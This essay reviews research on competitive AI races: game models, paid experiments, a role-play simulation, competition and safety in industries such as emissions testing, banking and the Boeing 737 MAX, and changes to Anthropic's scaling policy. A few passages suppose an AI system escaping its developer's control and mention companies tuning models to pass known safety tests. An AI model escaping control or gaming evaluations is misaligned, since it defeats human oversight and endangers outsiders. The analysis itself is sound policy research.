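Information usually makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it usually makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's, mainly because the rivals learn different things. The teams in the first model learn how able the others are and then choose once, so learning that a rival is close in ability only gives them a reason to cut corners. The firms in the second model learn what their rival is doing and can respond, so they can reward restraint.

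Even information about ability can make a race safer, depending on what it reveals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they discover that their capabilities are close. For example, in the formula for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that discovers it is ahead by 0.6 can be completely safe, but one that discovers it is ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually less risky when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

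Better monitoring can do harm as well as good, even when it reveals what firms are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because the first firm to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, so both may race until a disaster happens.

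In the model, each firm also suspects that its rival might be unwilling ever to stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop rarely race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and somewhat better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof instead of stopping first. If both wait, neither stops. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough that the firm that stops first can expect its rival to respond quickly.

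These results suggest that a regulator should be careful about what it publishes. An inspector who confirmed that a company had slowed down, without revealing how advanced its systems were, might reassure its rivals without telling them that the race was close. This would be difficult in practice, because the inspector would have to know a lot about the company's systems to confirm its pace, and rivals could probably guess some of what the inspector withheld.

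## Laboratory experiments on competition and risk

In the models, rivals calculate their best move, but real people may copy each other, panic or hold back out of conscience. Experimenters can study this behaviour by paying people to compete.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned an AI race into an online game. (Han also worked on the model of short and long races.) They recruited players through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paired them, with each player representing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on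 average.

Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But most of the money came from a prize of 100 points, worth £2, that went to whoever had gone furthest by the end. Players who tied split the prize.

Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. If every move was Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

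These rules make even a small lead valuable. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and earn 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright but runs a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns about 7. A player can therefore gain a lot by being slightly less safe than a careful rival, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

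Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They later added the 10 per cent group because a revised model predicted a clearer difference there.

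| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

The table covers the 338 players and 2,888 decisions in the main analysis, which starts from the second round. Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, but the three groups played at different times and came from different mixes of countries. When the analysis allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

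### What the players seemed to respond to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The paper takes its title from the finding that falling behind made players less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. Chance alone would produce an association that strong nearly 5 per cent of the time, and an analysis that left out players' opening moves showed no clear association. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose it again. At most, the data suggest that careful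 players may become less careful when they are behind.

These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing that their predictions had failed. If someone tests 20 associations and none is real, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent test. The copying result is strong enough in the main analysis that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result about falling behind is not. Both results narrowly missed the 5 per cent threshold in the kind of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The researchers also warn that each move depends on all the earlier ones, so the associations don't show that one move caused the next.

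Even a clear result would not have shown that competition makes people less safe, because every player had a rival and played under the same rules. Players may have chosen Unsafe so often only because it paid more in every round. A comparison group could have developed the technology alone, for a prize that didn't depend on anyone else's progress.

A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the concern about AI races is about harm to outsiders. Some players might have been more careful if their choices had endangered other people, and others might have been less careful if they had suffered none of the harm themselves.

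### When pay depends on rank

Tournament experiments can vary competition directly, for example by paying some people for their own scores and others for beating someone else. Suppose a player has one move left and is 10 points behind a rival who has finished. A safe move adds 5 points, while a gamble has an even chance of adding or subtracting 20. Players paid by the point earn more on average with the safe move, but those paid only for winning should gamble because they are certain to lose if they play safe.

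People often do behave this way, according to a short review of these studies by Fernández Domingos and Han. They take more risks when doing so could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. The results also vary with the rules of the contest, the players' gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests. These studies provide better evidence than the AI race game does that being behind encourages gambling. But a player who gambles with a score may not endanger anyone else, so the studies don't establish how competition affects people's concern for others.

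### Mice, money and "someone else will"

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested whether markets make people more willing to harm a third party. Some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and if they reached a deal, a mouse died. The mice were left over from animal research and would have been killed without the experiment. The experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the €10. In the market, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

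In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk says that people in markets with many buyers and sellers may justify their behavior by saying that it hardly affects the outcome. This is the argument from replaceability, that someone else will trade if they don't. The two-person market didn't test it, because the mouse lived if either person refused to trade.

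Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called Falk and Szech's claim about markets unfounded and argued that the results should be read the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round.

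To separate the effect of markets from the effect of repetition, Bartling and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
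| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

With the same number of rounds, the market made no significant difference. People who decided ten times had ten chances to be selfish, and one selfish choice was enough to count. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, about 57 per cent counted as selfish in both ten-round groups. That is still well above the one-round figures, so occasional lapses don't seem to fully explain the effect of repetition. Companies make safety decisions repeatedly, so they might sometimes lower their standards even without a rival.

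Bartling and Özdemir tested the "someone else will" excuse more directly. Their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could step in. In the published version (2023), they claim only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect. If they are right, the excuse should be less persuasive in a field that has largely condemned a project, as biologists have with mirror life, than in one where researchers still disagree, such as AI.

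### Forty-five versions of one question

The disagreement over the mice shows how much a result can depend on an experiment's design. To measure this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, and 95 teams submitted designs. The organizers picked 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead, and randomly assigned 18,123 people among those 45, about 400 to each. Every design compared a group that competed with one that didn't.

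In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Everyone earned 10p for each answer they said was correct, but people in the competition group could also win 70p by reporting a higher score than someone else. In another design, the best of 25 players at a computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. The puzzle design is closer to a technology race, because cheating helped people win.

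On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. This is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would have behaved worse about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition made no difference.

The results varied widely between designs. At the 5 per cent significance level, competition made behavior worse in eight designs and better in two, and the other 35 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimate that a design chosen at random would probably show an effect between −0.48 and +0.31 standard deviations. Much of this spread would remain even with very large samples. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten.

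Huber and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. The effect did not clearly differ between designs in which immoral behavior helped people win and designs in which it did not, although the study had limited power to detect such differences. Four designs in which the competing and non-competing groups dropped out at different rates may have exaggerated the average effect, which was about 0.065 without them.

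This is another reason to be careful with the AI race game, since it is also a single design, and a different but equally reasonable one might have produced a different result. But most of the 45 designs measured cheating, generosity or donations to charity, so their small average effect doesn't show that competition has only a small effect on safety.

### Playing at superpowers

People who know more about AI have simulated an AI race in a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The players usually formed four teams, representing the United States, China and a technology company from each. In each turn, the teams negotiated, chose policies and divided their research effort, sometimes secretly. A facilitator then decided what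 happened next, often using dice.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, students, insurers and people from think tanks, mainly in Europe and the United States. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

Several things happened repeatedly:

- Companies almost always raced when research was public. Those trying to build the most advanced AI left safety until very late or tried to get governments to pay for it.
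- No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.
- In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- A few games produced agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but teams often broke them. Games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation, and stopping development before the most advanced stage often helped.

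Even people who knew about the risks declined to wait, but the designers had built part of the race into the game. They wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they set goals that teams had to meet to win. The game also ended soon after someone built the most advanced AI, so a team that broke an agreement near the end, unlike a real government, had little time to suffer the consequences.

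Nobody ran the same game with and without a rival, or with weak and strong inspections, while keeping everything else the same. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote about the results. Their finding that pauses led to better endings therefore partly reflects their own judgment of how much a pause would help. They also had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

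Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. Their games are useful for generating hypotheses, such as the idea that a state may attack when it expects to lose a race, but can't be used to measure how likely such an attack is. Second-placed players also gamble in tournaments, which makes the hypothesis more plausible, though risking a score is very different from starting a war.

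### From players to companies and states

In the AI race game, players could lose only what they had earned in the race, and still received a fixed £2 for taking part. This is realistic in one respect, since a company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested. But the sums were small, so a setback was unlikely to frighten players much. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more desperate to win, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

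Its players also decided alone, with two minutes for each move. A company has managers, lawyers and a board who can take weeks over a decision, and it may have to answer to a regulator. It might therefore calculate its interests better than an individual would. Better calculation could help rivals to be careful in a stag hunt, but it would make haste more likely in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments also have concerns that small payments can't reproduce, including the fear of being conquered.

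Lay participants can still provide useful evidence about how people respond to a rival. If people with almost nothing at stake copy a rival's haste, the tendency doesn't depend on having billions of dollars to gain or on the unusual personalities of AI executives. Executives might copy more or less often, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 2.4 to them.

Researchers could learn more by having AI company staff play the same game, some with a rival and some without. Some setbacks could take money from a charity instead of the player. The stakes would still be small, but the results would show whether a rival makes people hastier when others bear the risk.

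## Competition and safety in other industries

Someone playing an online game for £2 has little to lose, but a garage that turns away customers or an aircraft maker that misses a large order may lose its business. Researchers have compared firms with and without close rivals in several industries. Most of these rivals were not assigned at random, so the comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be, but they involve real money and, in some cases, deaths.

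### Proteins solved in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from a public archive that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. They used facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the gene and organism a protein came from, to predict how often other researchers would cite each structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

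Teams raced each other on about 6 per cent of the less important proteins, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Teams finished the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein tested whether the drop in quality could be explained by important proteins being harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19 per cent of their structures in journals, so they had less to gain by being first. Their work was about as good as everyone else's on unimportant proteins, but clearly better on important ones. From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition accounts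 for about 0.4 standard deviations of the drop in quality, a figure they consider conservative. In a survey experiment, scientists in several fields also said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a project with more competition.

Later teams corrected most of the bad data by solving the same proteins again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The race therefore mainly wasted money rather than leaving science with lasting bad data, but that is reassuring only for work that can be redone.

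### Inspectors who need customers

In New York, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage charged at most $27 for a test but could earn thousands of dollars from a regular customer's repairs, so it had a good reason to be lenient.

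Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent, so a garage with one more neighbor let through about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had neighbors, which suggests that the others were lenient to keep customers. New garages were more lenient than established ones.

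The effect in New York may be small because most garages there already had plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area. Using data on more than 15 million inspections of older cars, they found that when a rival entered, the share of cars passing the emissions test at existing firms rose from 90 to about 95 per cent. Those firms were therefore rejecting about half as many polluting cars. The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals made little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several firms, they found almost no effect.

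Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in the areas that gained a rival. That is a surprisingly large increase for a change affecting about 5 per cent of cars, even though older cars produce most of the fleet's emissions. Firms also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. One explanation they suggest is that drivers learn about a fault even when the inspector passes the car, and then fix it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair a faulty exhaust, because the pollution mainly harms other people.

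Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, with firms competing beforehand for the contract. Another solution is to stop those being inspected from choosing their inspector. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a common fund and checked their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

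### Banks with less to lose

A bank's license is valuable if the bank expects good profits, and its owners lose that value if the bank fails. Suppose the owners have $10 million of their own money in a bank whose future profits are worth $50 million. A risky investment has an even chance of earning them $40 million or bankrupting the bank. They would lose $10 million on average, so they refuse. If new rivals reduce the bank's future profits to $10 million, the same investment would earn them $10 million on average. The owners don't count the losses of depositors or of the government that insures deposits.

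Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that increased competition was the reason American banks ran into trouble in the early 1980s after decades of relative calm. An earlier version from 1988 tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks), using data from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default.

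Competition can also make banks safer, because it lowers interest rates, which helps borrowers repay their loans. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used differences in when American states opened their borders to one another's banks between 1982 and 1995 to test which effect was stronger. A bank near a newly opened border faced more new competition than one farther away. Among 446 bank holding companies, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised risk by about 50 per cent, measured by how much share prices moved and how far they fell on their worst days.

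A natural experiment from the late nineteenth century also suggests that competition makes banks take more risks. At the time, anyone opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people had to raise twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared towns just above and below this cutoff after the 1880 census. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), lending grew about 20 percentage points less over ten years where it was harder to open a bank. Where it was easier, the local economy grew more, but banks were also more likely to fail in hard times. The government did not insure deposits then, so insurance can't be the only reason competition makes banks take risks.

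Two meta-analyses of research on banks found little connection between competition and stability. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) recoded those studies and added 35 others, for a total of 1,360 estimates. The average correlation was between −0.001 and −0.009, and economists would call even 0.07 small.

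An average near zero could mean that competition rarely matters, or that it makes some banks safer and others riskier. The studies also measure competition and stability in different ways. The natural experiments deserve more weight than an average study because they come closer to isolating the effect of competition, but they don't all agree. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) also used American deregulation and found that competition led banks to aim for more capital, which makes them safer, all else equal.

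### Hospitals that could not cut prices

English hospitals have competed both with and without fixed prices. In the 1990s, they negotiated prices with the health authorities and doctors who bought their services. Buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times but knew little about death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that more patients died after heart attacks where hospitals competed more, although waiting times fell.

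In 2006 the government gave patients a choice of hospitals and paid every hospital a fixed price for each treatment. Zack Cooper and colleagues reported in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) that deaths from heart attacks then fell faster in more competitive areas. For each standard deviation of additional competition, the death rate fell by about an extra 0.3 percentage points a year. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that where a standard measure of market concentration was 10 per cent lower, the death rate after heart attacks fell by about 3 per cent, without higher spending.

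Critics objected that people having heart attacks don't shop around for hospitals. The researchers chose heart attacks partly for that reason, since a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. They argued that better management would help emergency patients too. This is plausible, but the two studies examined the same reform with similar data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

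Fixed prices make firms compete on whatever else customers want, which isn't always quality. Patients want to survive, so hospitals have a reason to improve care. New York's garages also had fixed prices, but they had a reason to pass cars with dirty exhausts because the drivers wanted a certificate.

### What passengers and drivers can see

Until 1978, the US government controlled airline fares and routes. When it stopped, many people feared that airlines would save money on maintenance, but the accident rate continued to fall. This doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because the government kept its safety rules and planes were improving anyway.

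Competition may still have worked against safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. An airline in financial trouble could spend less on safety and hope that passengers wouldn't notice.

Car buyers couldn't judge safety either until the US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began its own ratings in 1995. It found that drivers of cars with the top rating in its original frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest. Some of that difference may be because people who buy safer cars also drive more carefully, but manufacturers clearly redesigned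 cars to earn better ratings.

Manufacturers also designed cars to do well in the test. In 2012 the institute started crashing cars on the front corner of the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for protecting the driver, and only one protected the passenger equally well. The institute then began rating the passenger side too.

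Ratings did less for people outside the car. Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer (2014) found that being in a crash with a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47 per cent, so a buyer who chooses a heavy car for safety puts others in danger. Emissions tests are meant to protect people outside the car, but Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official test and cut emissions only then. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' real emissions with the competition they faced and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

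### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with new engines that would use about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing was still deciding whether to replace its rival jet, the 737, with a completely new plane. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets and 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing approved the new model, the 737 MAX, the following month.

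The 737, designed in the 1960s, sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount its larger engines farther forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the tail. At first it worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. The plane had two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

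Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required the training. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. The FAA had also delegated much of the work of checking the plane to Boeing's own employees.

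On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months.

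Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion, and customers canceled hundreds of orders. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

### How far competition explains the crashes

Boeing hurried to update an old plane, and was very anxious to avoid simulator training for pilots, because it was competing with Airbus. A congressional investigation in 2020 listed this pressure among the main causes of the 737 MAX crashes. Airbus was under pressure from Boeing too, but it put its re-engined jet into service first and had no comparable disaster. Its job was easier because the A320 was a newer design with more room under its wings for larger engines.

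The choice of a single sensor is harder to blame on the race. The plane already had a second sensor, and Boeing's eventual fix included software that compared the two. Engineers had assumed that pilots would recognize a failure within seconds and know how to deal with it, a mistake they could have made without a rival. But because Boeing wanted to avoid pilot training, it had a reason not to draw attention to MCAS, so fewer people had a chance to find the mistake.

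A better-informed regulator could have stopped the plane without changing the competition. When the FAA allowed the MAX to return, it required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. If it had done so in 2017, Boeing would have paid Southwest the discount and probably kept most of its customers.

Boeing also had too few competitors for airlines to punish it quickly. Only Boeing and Airbus made such planes in large numbers, and Airbus had years of orders to fill, so an airline that no longer trusted Boeing would have had to wait for Airbus planes. Competition gave Boeing a motive to hurry and keep quiet, but bad management and weak oversight had more to do with whether that motive led to a crash.

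### When competition improves safety

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why competition helped in some and did harm in others.

| | Can buyers judge safety? | Price competition | Who bears most of the harm | Frequent failures | Outside check | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection in cars | Yes, from ratings | Yes | People in the car | Yes | Strong | Better |
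| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | No | Patients | Yes | Strong | Probably better |
| US airlines after 1978 | Hardly | Yes | Passengers | Minor ones | Strong | No clear harm |
| Banks | Hardly | Yes | Owners, depositors, taxpayers | No | Varies | Disputed |
| Emissions tests | They prefer leniency | No | Outsiders | Yes, but hard to trace | Easy to evade | Worse |

Five cases can't show how much each condition matters, but price competition alone doesn't decide the result. Carmakers compete on price and still made safer cars, while garages with fixed prices became more lenient. Who gets hurt seems to matter more, because customers have little reason to reward a firm for protecting strangers. An outside check can make up for this, as it did in the Covid vaccine race, but only if the firm can't easily deceive or choose the checker.

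Firms and regulators learn what to fix from frequent failures. Airlines have few crashes but many near misses, which American pilots have been able to report confidentially to a NASA system since 1976. If a fault causes a crash once in a million flights but a warning sign once in a thousand, investigators will usually see hundreds of warnings before anyone dies. The 737 MAX had made far fewer than a million flights when the first one crashed.

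Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, meets these conditions for some dangers but not for others:

- **Visibility.** Customers soon notice when a model gives wrong answers or deletes their files. They can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a virus. Published safety tests could help, but companies may prepare for a known test as carmakers did for the driver's side.
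- **Price.** AI companies compete on price as well as ability, so computing power and staff time spent on safety can put them at a disadvantage if customers don't notice the benefit.
- **Outsiders.** Customers suffer from an unreliable model, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack or a system that escaped human control would probably be outsiders.
- **Frequency.** Small errors happen every day and are cheap to learn from. A catastrophe might come with few clear warnings, and companies may keep the warnings they get to themselves.
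- **Regulation.** The European Union requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The companies do much of the testing themselves, however, as Boeing did.

Competition should therefore make AI more reliable at what customers pay for, much as it made cars safer for the people inside. We have much less reason to expect competition to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people. Safety audits like the ones six companies accepted in September 2026 could help. But if AI companies can choose among auditors who compete for their business, the auditors will be in much the same position as New York's garages.

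## How AI companies' safety commitments fare under competition

AI companies wrote most of their own safety rules and can change them at any time, whereas New York's garages could only apply the state's emissions rules leniently. The companies usually publish their changes, so outsiders can see how safety commitments change as competitors catch up.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build a model before the protections for it were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement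 welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own, because accepting that excuse could start a race to the bottom. It allowed for substantially loosening its commitments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

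| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards lag, whatever rivals do |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It keeps the promise, but adds in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It no longer requires its current level of security to stop sophisticated insiders |
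| 3.0, February 2026 | It separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It clarifies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It redefines the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

The promise therefore weakened in stages. Some of the changes had little to do with rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security to defend against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers it was guarding against came mainly from outside users. But it first had to put that security into effect the same month, so convenience may have played a part.

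In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained the largest change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all developers held back but a developer that holds back alone achieves little. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore abandoned the promise because of what it expected to happen, before any rival had forced it to. Dafoe suggested that military pressure also usually works through expectations.

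Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time the trials finished, the company had more powerful models. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

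Vague tests and difficult engineering would be problems for a monopolist too, but a monopolist could wait until it had solved them. A company with competitors risks falling behind if it waits, so competition seems to be a necessary part of Anthropic's explanation.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

The collective action argument works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose four companies already sell models that would help a terrorist make a virus. A fifth company that refuses to sell one achieves almost nothing, because the terrorist can use the others.

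Now suppose the danger is that an AI escapes its developer's control, and that each of five companies independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of one. The chance that at least one company does so is 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent, so stopping removes nearly all of the 2 per cent risk that company posed. The company may still worry about losing influence over the others, but it can't argue that stopping would make no difference.

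Anthropic's policy puts some limits on using rivals' behavior as a justification. Under version 3.4, if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose the board.

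### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
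| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for about the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No delay required, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

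This resembles a good strategy in a stag hunt, since Anthropic promises to be careful if the others are. But the promise requires a lot of evidence that they are. If there are four rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to show it is careful, the chance that all four can is only 41 per cent. The first commitment also expires when a rival catches up, so it could provide at most roughly as much time as Anthropic's lead.

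These commitments may soon matter. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly increase. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate would have the effect of an 81-fold increase.

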